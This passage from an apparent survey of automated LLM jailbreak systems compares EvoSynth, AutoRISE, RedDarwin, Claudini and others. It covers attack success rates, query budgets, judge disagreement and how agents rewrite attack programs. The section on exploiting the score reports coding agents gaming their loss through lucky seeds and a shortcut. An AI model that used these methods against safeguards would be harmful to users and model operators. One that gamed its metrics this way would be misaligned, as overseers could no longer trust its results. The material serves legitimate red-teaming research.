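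Part of the benefit may also come from making up for a weak attacker. The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, which reached 77.5% on this target without the document. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, reached 89.7% without it and 95.3% with it. Switching to Qwen3 8B therefore helped almost as much as giving GPT-4o mini the document.

Validation does not always pick the best version. On AgentHarm with MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code, the fourth revision raised the validation score from 18.5% to 28.1% but lowered the test score from 28.8% to 20.8%. There were only 20 validation cases, and the new version relied more on two tools. Its test score was just below MAJIC's 22.6% and RedCodeAgent's 20.9%, although the paper's conclusion claims that RedEvoAgent beat existing automatic methods in every setting.

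RedEvoAgent is tested on different cases from the ones it learned from. AutoRedTeamer keeps updating its memory during testing, so later requests benefit from earlier ones. However, RedEvoAgent's attacker gets up to 20 steps per case. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test that freezes what the attacker has learned and allows one attack per case, which separates reusable knowledge from the benefit of more tries.

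Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on the strength and variety of the toolbox. The document can rank and order the seven tools, but if they all fail, a person or an agent like the one in AutoRedTeamer's first phase has to add new ones. Much larger collections have the same problem. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent with more than 45 attack strategies. Its developers acknowledge that no fixed catalogue can be complete, and they have not formally compared the agent's choices with those of human experts.

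## How the systems compare under common conditions

The six systems that plan attacks or combine tactics differ in nearly everything that can affect a success rate.

| System | What it searches | What it remembers | Turns | Source of tactics | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | Plans for a conversation | Nothing from one request to the next | Up to 7 | A planner model, afresh for each request | None |
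| AutoDAN-Turbo | Tactics, alone or combined | Each tactic, its gain in score and the answer that came before it | 1 | Its own earlier attempts | Up to 300,000 queries to the target |
| Rainbow Teaming | Pairings of a tactic with a risk category | The best prompt for each pairing | 1 | Ten styles that its designers chose | About 224,000 or 448,000 model calls |
| WildTeaming | Random combinations of tactics | Nothing | 1 | Users' prompts in chat logs | GPT-4 labels for 16,854 prompts |
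| h4rm3l | Chains of text transformations | Successful chains | 1 | Hand-written transformations and 22 example attacks | Up to 100 queries to the target per search round |
| AutoRedTeamer | Combinations of complete attacks | Which attacks worked on earlier requests | 1 | Published papers | 82 model calls |

Some papers measure preparation effort in queries to the target and others in calls to any model, so the figures are hard to compare. The published success rates are also hard to compare because each team chose its own targets, budget and judge. Two papers avoid part of this problem by running several systems on the same requests, but they rank the systems differently.

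### Two side-by-side tests

Zhou and colleagues compared AutoRedTeamer with four other systems on HarmBench. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the average number of calls to any language model per request.

| System | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Calls made beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82%, 14 | 69%, 16 | 96%, 9 | 28%, 12 | 82 |
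| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67%, 8 | 76%, 6 | 96%, 3 | 2%, 258 | 60,000 |
| TAP | 60%, 762 | 66%, 683 | 88%, 632 | 5%, 723 | None listed |
| PAIR | 60%, 26 | 53%, 27 | 81%, 25 | 4%, 25 | None listed |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18%, 4 | 16%, 4 | 71%, 4 | 0%, 4 | 6,000 |

AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate is 7 points higher than AutoRedTeamer's on GPT-4o and equal to it on Mixtral. Once AutoDAN-Turbo has a library, it also needs fewer calls per request on three of the four targets. The caption to these results is therefore wrong that AutoRedTeamer has a higher success rate at a lower cost on every model. The 46% reduction in the abstract matches the comparison with PAIR on Llama 3.1 70B (14 calls against 26).

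AutoRedTeamer still needs far fewer calls when preparation is included. On Llama 3.1 70B, AutoDAN-Turbo with a finished library uses six fewer calls per request than AutoRedTeamer, so it would take about 10,000 requests to offset the 60,000 calls used to build the library.

AutoRedTeamer's clearest lead is on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where none of the other four systems passed 5%. A static attack that used a fixed template and no search did better than those four, reaching 14%.

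The test conditions probably explain part of Rainbow Teaming's low scores. It had to attack requests that someone else chose, which it does poorly, and its limit of 6,000 calls was less than 3% of what its designers used for a full grid.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the second comparison in *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts*, the paper that introduced EvoSynth. They ran EvoSynth and earlier systems against seven models on HarmBench's 200 short requests. EvoSynth could send the target at most 180 queries per request, and every other system was allowed at least as many. An attack counted as successful only if at least two of three judge models gave the target's answer the top score. This panel agreed with human annotators on 91.2% of 1,500 answers.

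| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 Chat | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 52.5% | 88.5% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 27.5% | 22.5% | 87.5% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 66.2% |
| PAIR | 10.0% | 58.0% | 86.5% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 65.0% |
| TAP | 6.5% | 37.5% | 80.0% | 74.0% | 84.0% | 58.2% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 10.5% | 23.5% | 35.0% | 70.5% | 85.0% | 51.4% |
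| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.0% | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 63.0% | 49.7% |
| Crescendo | 0.0% | 6.0% | 32.5% | 46.0% | 62.5% | 35.4% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 4.0% | 10.5% | 79.5% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 35.4% |
| Chain of Attack | 0.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% | 18.5% | 8.9% |

The averages also cover Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-Max. EvoSynth averaged 95.9%. The paper claims eleven baselines but lists results for thirteen. The count of eleven probably excludes CodeAttack and RedQueen, which the paper mentions separately when it describes the baselines.

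PAIR, the simplest method here, finished 14 points ahead of AutoRedTeamer and 15 ahead of AutoDAN-Turbo. On GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, the two targets that both papers used, the rates of these two more elaborate systems differ by no more than 4 points between the papers. But PAIR's rate was higher in the second paper, by 25 points on GPT-4o and 19 on Llama 3.1 70B, and Rainbow Teaming's was higher by 38 and 27 points.

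A larger budget may explain much of PAIR's improvement. PAIR averaged 25 to 27 calls to all models combined in the AutoRedTeamer test, while Chen and colleagues allowed it at least 180 queries to the target alone.

Nine tenths of PAIR's lead over AutoRedTeamer comes from two of the seven target models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5 Chat. On the other five, PAIR is ahead by only 2 points on average.

### Extra tries and chance

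A larger budget can put a weaker attack in first place. Suppose attack A works on 40% of tries and attack B on 20%, and that each try is independent. The chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

where $p$ is the chance per try. With ten tries, attack B succeeds on $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%, of requests. With three tries, attack A succeeds on $1-0.6^{3}$, or 78%. A table of success rates would rank B above A, although A is twice as likely to work each time.

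At the other extreme, if 20% of requests always worked and the rest never did, ten tries per request would still give a 20% success rate. Most attacks fall somewhere between these cases, so converting a success rate from one budget to another requires knowing how results vary from try to try.

Chance also affects rankings. For a success rate of 50% on 200 requests, the usual 95% margin of error is

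$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{200}} = 0.069$$

or about 7 points either way. The margin for the gap between two such systems is about 10 points if their errors are independent, and usually somewhat smaller if both attack the same requests, because a request that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

The AutoRedTeamer test used 240 requests, so AutoDAN-Turbo's 7-point lead on GPT-4o is weak evidence that it is the better attack on that model. AutoRedTeamer's 15-point lead on Llama 3.1 70B is probably real. PAIR's 25-point rise on GPT-4o is also too large to be due to chance, so the remaining explanation is the test conditions.

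### What MT-JailBench holds constant

A published attack is a complete package, so a high score may reflect a good method, a large budget or a lenient judge. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, rebuilt five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable modules to tell these apart. (This is a different Zhang from the lead author of *RedEvoAgent*.) There are five modules:

- The attack strategy, $\pi$, gives overall guidance for the conversation, such as a plan or a fixed pattern.
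- Prompt generation, $G$, turns that guidance into messages, either all in advance or one at a time.
- The evaluation function, $E$, scores each answer.
- Prompt refinement rewrites a message that failed.
- Flow control, $C$, decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

One turn of an attack on request $x$ looks like this:

$$q_t \sim G(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t}), \quad r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \quad e_t = E(r_t, x), \quad a_t = C(H_t, e_t)$$

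Here $q_t$ is the message, $r_t$ is the answer from target $M$, $e_t$ is the score, $a_t$ is the next action, and $H$ is the conversation so far. If $a_t$ is a retry, refinement changes $q_t$ and the turn runs again.

The five attacks were Crescendo, ActorBreaker, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door write a sequence of messages in advance and adjust it when the target resists. All five used Qwen2.5 32B as the attacker and the same 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B.

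Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks under two budgets. The small one allowed ten messages to the target, three retries per turn and no restarts. The large one allowed 50 messages and gave each attack roughly the resources of its original version, such as ten plans for X-Teaming and five actors for ActorBreaker. Both budgets limited conversations to five turns, so even the large one is below X-Teaming's default of seven turns and 70 messages.

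They also counted successes in two ways, first with each attack's own judge and then only where three different judges agreed. Averaging their results over the four targets gives:

| Attack | Own judge, large budget | Own judge, small budget | All three judges, large budget | All three judges, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 88.7% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
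| X-Teaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

With the smaller budget, ActorBreaker scored 29 points lower, X-Teaming 23 and Chain of Attack 20, according to their own judges. All three depend on retrying with another actor, with another plan or from an earlier turn. Crescendo's score hardly changed. On GPT-4o it was 5 points higher with the smaller budget, but that difference is eight requests and is probably due to chance.

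The choice of judge made an even bigger difference. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. The judges were all GPT-4o with different instructions, so the instructions alone caused the disagreement. On the answers Foot-in-the-Door obtained, the judge written for Chain of Attack counted fewer than half as many successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge.

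Requiring the judges to agree is somewhat unfair to Foot-in-the-Door and Chain of Attack. If an attack stops as soon as a lenient judge marks an answer as a success, it doesn't keep trying for one that a strict judge would also accept. Crescendo and X-Teaming used the strictest of the three judges to steer their attacks, so the other judges were more likely to agree that those attacks had succeeded. Steering all five attacks with the same judge would have been a better test.

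With the strict count and the small budget, Crescendo comes first on three of the four targets and X-Teaming on the fourth, GPT-5. The average gap is only 3 points, well within chance, so the ranking is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' view that Crescendo searches efficiently despite its simpler design. With the large budget, X-Teaming leads by 12 points. A red team that can send fifty messages per request should probably prefer X-Teaming, but one limited to ten has little reason to.

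The version of X-Teaming rebuilt in *MT-JailBench* moves to the next turn only if the score beats the best so far, whereas the published system moves on unless the score has fallen. The stricter rule causes more retries, which quickly use up a ten-message budget.

### Which parts matter

Zhang and colleagues tested which module contributes most by starting from Crescendo and replacing one module at a time with its equivalent from the other attacks, keeping the best version at each stage. They used only GPT-4o as the target, with a limit of 20 messages. Replacing Crescendo's prompt generation lowered success substantially, while changes to refinement and flow control had smaller effects. Of the five attacks, only Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message based on the target's last answer, which may be why their generators did well.

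This test puts planning at a disadvantage. To make the modules fit together, the researchers gave X-Teaming's generator a single plan and ActorBreaker's a single actor, although both attacks were designed to try several.

CrescendoX combines Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. It beat both source attacks on 19 of 21 models, with the same 20-message limit and no restarts. It averaged 71% over the 21 models, compared with 55% for Crescendo and 51% for X-Teaming.

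These averages suggest that refinement and flow control matter more than the paper implies. CrescendoX averaged 20 points higher than X-Teaming, which differs only in prompt generation, and 16 points higher than Crescendo, which differs only in refinement and flow control. Prompt generation may still account for most of the variation across all five attacks, because three of them had much weaker generators.

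The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where plain Crescendo did best. The Sonnet 4.5 results are the sharpest reversal between any of these papers:

| Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | EvoSynth paper | *MT-JailBench* |
|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 52.5% | 3.1% |
| Crescendo | 0.0% | 30.8% |

X-Teaming's drop is probably due mostly to its smaller budget. It had one plan and 20 messages in *MT-JailBench*, whereas on earlier Claude models it had needed several plans per success. Budget can't explain Crescendo's result, because Crescendo did better with the smaller one. The two teams must have implemented, configured or judged it differently. Their results for Chain of Attack on GPT-4o are just as far apart, at 12% in the EvoSynth paper and 92.5% in *MT-JailBench*, as scored by the attack's own judge.

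### Plans against repeated sampling

X-Teaming's own ablations left open whether its many plans help because they differ or because each one is a fresh start. Zhang and colleagues came closer to an answer by running two versions of an attack up to 15 times on each request. Both versions used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. One used X-Teaming's generator with a new plan for each run. The other used Crescendo's generator with a fixed strategy and relied on random variation in the attacker model's wording.

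Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming's generator improved more slowly and ended at about the same level. A generator can therefore reach a high success rate without written plans, at least against the two targets tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

The plans did not make the conversations much more varied either. The researchers measured how similar the messages from different runs were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning:

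| Target | Generator | First message | Average over all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Crescendo | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | X-Teaming | 0.756 | 0.784 |
| GPT-4o | Crescendo | 0.811 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4o | X-Teaming | 0.772 | 0.809 |

X-Teaming's first messages were slightly more varied, but the difference almost disappeared over the whole conversation. Conversations that open differently seem to converge as the attacker steers them toward the same request.

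X-Teaming's plans may still be useful despite this result, because the two generators also differ in other ways. Crescendo's generator may write better messages, which would make up for a lack of variety. A cleaner test would compare 15 runs of X-Teaming's generator using the same plan with 15 runs each using a different plan.

### Reproducing published results

The published success rates are mostly correct, even though they vary this much between papers, according to Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They built a system of coding agents that reads a jailbreak paper, writes a working version of the attack and checks it against the paper. For each attack, they matched the original target, requests, settings and judge as closely as they could.

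Across 30 attacks, the reproduced success rate was on average 0.26 percentage points above the published one. The average is this small because errors in both directions largely cancelled out. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and the typical gap was 5.7 points. PAIR scored 64% against a published 62%, TAP 86% against 94%, and MAJIC 86% against 94.5%. None of the six systems in the table at the start of this section was among the 30, so their figures have not been checked this way.

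The near-zero average difference slightly overstates how closely the reproductions matched the published figures. When a reproduction fell more than 10 points short, a second coding agent tried to find and fix the cause, but it did not do this when a reproduction scored too high. The extra work reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the overall average would have been about 1.5 points below the published figures, which is still close.

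Reproductions of an attack work much better when the team rebuilding it has the original code. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the developers' code as a reference. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% reported in the original papers. For one complex multi-turn attack, the code added 48.6 points. The team chose some of the five because their reproductions had gained the most, so they are not a random sample. Even so, a team that rebuilds a rival system from its description can easily and unintentionally produce a much weaker version.

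The team also ran all 30 attacks on ten targets, using the same requests and the same judge. Attacks that revise their prompts using the target's answers averaged 60.3%, the highest of any type. On GPT-5.1, however, they averaged 26.8%, while attacks that draw several candidates and keep the best averaged 50.9%. That lead is weak further evidence for repeated sampling, because it comes from two of the group's five attacks, which are variants of the same attack and scored 94% and 90%. The other three average about 23.5%, slightly less than the attacks that use feedback.

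### Published attacks on newer models

Ma and colleagues provide the broadest recent test of old attacks, with their run of 47 published methods before RedDarwin revised them. The average success rate on 50 AdvBench requests was 18.8%, but it varied widely by target:

| Attack, before revision | Qwen3.7 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 36% | 58% | 74% | 14% | 45.5% |
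| ActorBreaker | 56% | 42% | 50% | 10% | 39.5% |
| TAP | 8% | 12% | 96% | 14% | 32.5% |
| h4rm3l | 6% | 0% | 88% | 0% | 23.5% |
| PAIR | 16% | 4% | 48% | 6% | 18.5% |
| Chain of Attack | 16% | 20% | 38% | 0% | 18.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 10% | 4% | 34% | 6% | 13.5% |
| Average of all 47 | 17% | 14% | 39% | 5% | 18.8% |

Thirty of the 47 attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.6 Luna. DeepSeek V4 Flash was much more vulnerable, and TAP still worked on 96% of requests to it. An attack's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works, because success depends heavily on the target model.

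Ma and colleagues wrote their own versions of all 47 attacks from the papers and any available code, and ran each with fixed settings. Rebuilt attacks can lose much of their effectiveness, so some scores are probably too low. This may particularly affect AutoDAN-Turbo and h4rm3l, which depend on a long search before the attack. The team also had an interest in the comparison, since lower starting scores make RedDarwin's revisions look better. X-Teaming, AutoRedTeamer, Rainbow Teaming and WildTeaming were not among the 47.

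Poor implementations are unlikely to be the only reason for the low average. Fang and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 120B on AdvBench, and their 30 attacks had an average success rate of 9.1%, lower than the 14% in the RedDarwin test. The two collections of attacks overlap only partly and the judges differed, but both teams found that most published attacks fail on this model.

Crescendo also did well in a further test on different requests, averaging 42% on StrongREJECT across seven models without any revision, including 52% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. It dates from April 2024 and has neither a tactic library nor written plans.

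## Systems that write attack programs

Crescendo handles refusals with a hand-written rule that stays the same every time the attack runs. A system that searches over attack programs can rewrite such rules.

### What a program opens to change

Four parts of an attack that designers usually fix in advance become editable:

| Part of the attack | In a system that combines tactics | An edit that a program allows |
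|---|---|---|
| Branching | The designers set the order of the steps | Start with tactic A on one target and tactic B on another |
| Stored state | The designers decide what the system remembers | Count refusals and change tactic after the second |
| Calls to other models | Each model has a set role, such as attacker or judge | Ask an extra model for three drafts and send the best one |
| Retries | The limit and the rule for retrying never change | Stop early if the scores have stopped improving |

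In principle, a search over programs can produce every attack the earlier systems could, but that does not make good attacks easier to find. Many edits break the code or have no effect, and finding out requires running the program against a target. h4rm3l's search did worse when it had only generic code to work with. The results therefore depend heavily on the feedback an editing agent receives and on the rule for keeping its changes.

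Chen and colleagues released EvoSynth in November 2025. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) followed with *Claudini* in March, Gautam and colleagues with AutoRISE in April, and Ma and colleagues with RedDarwin in October.

| System | What it edits | Feedback | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | Programs that turn a request into an opening prompt | The judge's score and the target's answer | Finished programs, with a running value for each |
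| Claudini | Optimisation algorithms that need the target's weights | A numerical measure of how close the attack came | Every version and its results |
| AutoRISE | One file containing the whole attack procedure | A composite score and a detailed breakdown | Edits that raise the score, plus notes on all edits |
| RedDarwin | Programs rebuilt from 47 published attacks | Success rates on four models and full records of the attempts | Programs that beat the ones they came from, plus records of all attempts |

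### How EvoSynth rewrites its code

EvoSynth divides the work among four agents, all running on DeepSeek V3.2. Each test request starts a new session:

1. The reconnaissance agent picks a general category of attack and writes a specific concept for it, drawing on a record of past successes and failures.
2. The algorithm creation agent writes a Python program based on the concept and tries it on the target. If the program crashes or the judge scores the answer below 3 out of 5, the agent rewrites the code, using the score and the answer as feedback.
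3. The exploitation agent chooses a program, runs it to get an opening prompt, and continues the conversation for up to five turns.
4. The coordinator checks the result. After a failure, it decides whether the concept or the program was at fault and sends the work back to the agent responsible.

The session ends when an answer scores 5 or after 15 rounds of refinement.

EvoSynth's programs control only part of the attack. Chen and colleagues define a program as a function that turns the request into the first prompt. It can branch, store information and call other models while it builds that prompt, but the exploitation agent handles the conversation and the coordinator handles retries, both following a procedure the researchers wrote. h4rm3l's programs also stop once they have produced a prompt. The main difference is that EvoSynth rewrites a program after reading the target's answer.

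### Choosing among EvoSynth's programs

To choose between programs, EvoSynth keeps a value $Q$ for each pairing of a concept with a program. After a session, it moves the value slightly towards the reward $R$, which is the judge's final score:

$$Q \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q + \eta R$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. If program A has a value of 3.0 and succeeds with a score of 5, its new value is $0.9 \times 3.0 + 0.1 \times 5 = 3.2$. If it then fails with a score of 1, its value falls to $0.9 \times 3.2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.98$. Each result changes the value only a little, so one lucky success cannot make a program dominate.

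The exploitation agent then picks programs at random, favouring those with higher values. The chance of choosing program $t$ is proportional to $e^{Q_t/\beta}$, where $Q_t$ is the program's value and a smaller $\beta$ favours high-valued programs more strongly. With the default $\beta$ of 0.5, a program valued at 3.2 has a 60% chance of being chosen over one valued at 3.0.

This rule may matter less than its prominence in the paper suggests. The reconnaissance agent keeps writing new concepts, so the same concept and program may seldom be paired twice. The sample code in the paper's appendix also selects programs by a stored performance score, regardless of the concept. Most sessions were also short, with about 90% reaching their highest score within six rounds of refinement.

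### EvoSynth's results

In the seven-model HarmBench comparison, EvoSynth had an average attack success rate of 95.9% under its cap of 180 queries per request. Its lowest rate was 85.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33 points above X-Teaming. It reached at least 94.5% on each of the other six models.

The query cap applies to each request separately, but EvoSynth carries its programs, their values and its history from one request to the next. If it spends a hundred queries developing a program on an early request, it can reuse that program later without those queries counting toward the new request's cap. X-Teaming lacks this advantage because it starts afresh on each request. The 95.9% therefore reflects both EvoSynth's ability to write a program that works on a new request and its ability to reuse one that worked before.

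The system used about half of its programs on at least 45% of requests, and a fifth on more than 80%. Chen and colleagues treat these figures as evidence that the programs transfer well between requests. However, the figures count how often the system deployed a program, which can be high even if the program does not always succeed.

### Claudini's different threat model

Claudini's agent rewrites the algorithm that finds strings of tokens that force a model to produce a chosen output, rather than writing the strings itself. Claudini builds on attacks such as GCG and, like them, needs the target's weights, so it cannot run directly on closed models such as Claude or GPT-5.

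The algorithm tries to minimise a loss:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the input including the attack string, $t_1$ to $t_T$ are the tokens of the chosen output, and $p$ is the probability the model gives each token, given those before it. The loss falls as the chosen output becomes more likely. This gives the agent much finer feedback than a judge's verdict, because an edit that brings the attack only slightly closer to success still lowers the loss.

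The agent is Claude Code running Opus 4.6. It starts with the code and results of more than 30 published methods. In each round it studies the existing results, writes a new algorithm, runs it on a computing cluster and reads the loss. Every algorithm gets the same amount of computation, so the agent can't improve its score just by searching for longer. No rule removes weak versions, and the agent can return to any earlier one. At the end, the researchers rank all versions on outputs the agent has not seen.

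### What the Claudini agent achieved

In one run, the agent attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request. In the first version of the paper, the best algorithm succeeded on 40% of 40 other requests, while no existing method passed 10%. The revised paper reports 80% for the best algorithm and 47.5% for the best existing method. The lead is about the same in percentage points, but existing methods score much higher than in the first version.

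A second run used random sequences of tokens as the chosen outputs, so that an algorithm could not succeed by exploiting their meaning. Panfilov and colleagues compared several coding agents with the best published method after an automatic tool, Optuna, had tuned its settings:

| Source of the algorithm | Loss on the outputs used for development | Loss on new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
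| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, excluding a shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best published method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |

The losses vary widely between outputs, so the small gap between Opus and Kimi means little. The larger gaps suggest that the choice of agent matters a lot. GLM 5.1 did not match a published method with tuned settings on the same kind of task.

The algorithms from this run also worked on a task they were not built for. Meta-SecAlign-70B is an open model trained to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in data). The best algorithms from Opus and Kimi made it follow a harmless planted instruction in all 50 test cases, while the best tuned method succeeded in 82%. The first version of the paper listed 56% for the best existing method.

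### When the agent exploits the score

An agent that can edit code can also find ways to improve its score without improving the attack. In the run against the safeguard model, Claude's legitimate changes lowered the loss to 1.188. It then searched for lucky random seeds and started each run from the previous run's result. These tricks reduced the loss to 0.028 but did not help on new requests.

Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 produced a subtler shortcut. The input was long enough to hold the chosen output, so it used that output as the starting point of the search. The resulting algorithm's loss on new outputs was 0.04, the lowest in that comparison, because the shortcut works for every output in the test. On Meta-SecAlign, however, the algorithm did worse than the best tuned published method. Testing on new examples of the same task was therefore not enough to expose the problem.

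### AutoRISE's single file

AutoRISE returns to the black-box setting. Its agent, again Claude Code with Opus 4.6, can edit only one Python file. That file controls nearly everything about the attack, including the prompt templates, the mix of tactics, the choice of targets and the loop that runs the attempts. The agent cannot edit the scoring code.

The first version of the file has nine known tactics. In each cycle the agent reads the last results, writes down why it thinks the score moved, edits the file and runs it for five minutes. The score is

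$$S = 0.6\,r + 0.1\,d + 0.1\,n + 0.1\,c + 0.1\,g$$

where every term runs from 0 to 1:

- $r$ is the share of attempts that succeed.
- $d$ measures how different the prompts are from one another.
- $n$ is the share of prompts that do not closely resemble any from the last three cycles.
- $c$ is the share of eight harm categories with at least three successes.
- $g$ is the share of target models with at least one success.

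AutoRISE keeps an edit only if $S$ rises. Suppose an edit raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers $n$ from 0.9 to 0.5, because the new prompts resemble recent ones. The first change adds 0.03 to $S$ and the second subtracts 0.04, so AutoRISE reverts the edit even though the attack succeeded more often. Including $n$ in the score directly addresses the repetition that affects systems such as RedAgent.

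AutoRISE's published algorithm compares each edit's score with the previous cycle's score, even if the previous edit was rejected. Taken literally, this rule could accept an edit that scores lower than the current file. For example, if the current file scores 0.70 and a rejected edit scores 0.60, the next edit would be accepted with a score of 0.65. This may only be loose notation.

Besides the score, the agent sees the success rate of each tactic, the results for each target, the judges' reasons and samples of the answers. A notes file records each idea and its outcome, including failures, so a record remains even when an edit is reverted.

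Three models from different companies act as judges, and an attempt counts as a success if at least two of them label it one. With the first set of judging instructions, the panel's verdicts matched human labels only 71% of the time on average across three datasets, because the panel often counted answers as successes when they discussed a harmful topic without helping. New instructions raised the figure to 90%. The same panel guided the search and counted the final successes.

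### What AutoRISE's 17-point gain compares

Gautam and colleagues ran AutoRISE twice and turned the successful prompts from each run into a benchmark of 200:

| Benchmark | Models attacked during development | Cycles | Successful prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRISE-Standard | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 3 | 36 | 579 | $41 |
| AutoRISE-Frontier | GPT-5.4, o4-mini | 150 | 258 | $75 |

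The two runs took about 15 hours and cost $116 in total. Each success cost about 7 cents in the first run and 29 cents in the second.

The researchers then sent these prompts and eight existing sets of prompts, all unchanged, to five models that neither run had attacked. The two strongest of the eight were JBDistill-Bench, a selection of effective prompts from existing attacks, and WildJailbreak, which comes from the WildTeaming project.

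| Model | AutoRISE-Standard | AutoRISE-Frontier | JBDistill-Bench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.0% | 43.5% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.5% | 41.6% | 33.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.0% | 40.5% | 24.6% | 11.8% |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 44.5% | 10.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Average | 40.0% | 35.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |

The reported gain of 17 percentage points (40.0% versus 23.0%) comes from comparing one collection of prompts with another. Rival systems could not adapt their prompts to these models in this comparison, so the result does not show that AutoRISE would beat X-Teaming or TAP in a live test.

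The comparison also favours AutoRISE in two ways. Its prompts had all succeeded at least once during development, while some of the other sets, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, consist largely of plain requests not designed to get past a refusal. AutoRISE writes its own requests within each harm category, so it can avoid the hard ones, as Rainbow Teaming can.

Much of AutoRISE-Standard's 17.0-point lead over JBDistill-Bench comes from GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller relative of a model that AutoRISE-Standard attacked during development. Without GPT-4.1 mini, the lead falls to 8.5 points. AutoRISE-Standard did slightly worse than JBDistill-Bench on Kimi K2.5 and clearly worse than WildJailbreak on Grok 4.

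AutoRISE-Frontier is probably the more useful set for testing an unfamiliar model, since it scored above 40% on four of the five models. But it scored only 8.5% on GPT-5.2, and 12.2% and 26.8% on the two models it had attacked during development. Individual prompts were also unreliable. When the researchers resent prompts that had worked before, they succeeded about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and about 43% on o4-mini.

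### RedDarwin's starting population

RedDarwin builds on more earlier work than the other two black-box systems. Ma and colleagues rebuilt 47 published attacks as programs that take the same inputs (a request, a target and some settings) and return the full conversation and the final answer. Each program includes the original attack's search, retries and conversation handling, if it had them. The editing agent can therefore change how TAP prunes its tree or when Crescendo stops trying, which EvoSynth's programs don't control.

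The agent, Kimi K3 running in a coding tool, can revise one attack program, combine parts of two, or write a new one after studying the existing programs and past results. RedDarwin uses h4rm3l's offspring rule to choose which two programs to combine.

The agent tries each candidate on 50 AdvBench requests against four models, reads the records of the attempts, edits the code and tries again. RedDarwin keeps the result if its average success rate beats that of a reference:

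- for a revision, the original attack
- for a combination, its two parents
- for a new attack, related programs in the collection

A program that fails this test is removed from the collection, but the record of its attempts remains available. For example, one rejected combination scored only 36.5%, but the agent reused part of it in a later program that succeeded on every development request against all four models.

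RedDarwin produced 72 candidates and kept 65. Revision raised the average success rate of the 47 attacks from 18.8% to 47.3%, and 44 of them improved. TAP's rate rose from 32.5% to 91.5%, while AutoDAN-Turbo's fell from 13.5% to 2.5%. These figures overstate the improvement, because the agent had edited the programs to succeed on the same requests and models used to measure it.

Each candidate took an average of 156 calls to the editing model and nearly seven hours, including pauses and the time needed to run the attacks. All 72 took about 500 hours in total, although a team could run many of them at once.

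### RedDarwin on new requests and models

For a fairer test, Ma and colleagues froze the programs and tried 16 of them on 50 StrongREJECT requests. They chose the five original attacks with the highest development scores and the best five revisions, three combinations and three new attacks. They used seven target models, three of which had not been used in development.

The 11 evolved programs averaged 76.3% across all seven models, and the five originals averaged 38.5%. On the three unseen models alone, the averages were 64.6% and 37.5%. Breaking the results down by type shows how much each group lost on unfamiliar ground:

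| Programs | Development requests, four development models | New requests, same four models | New requests, three unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five originals | 50.2% | 39.2% | 37.5% |
| Five revisions | 85.1% | 78.9% | 66.1% |
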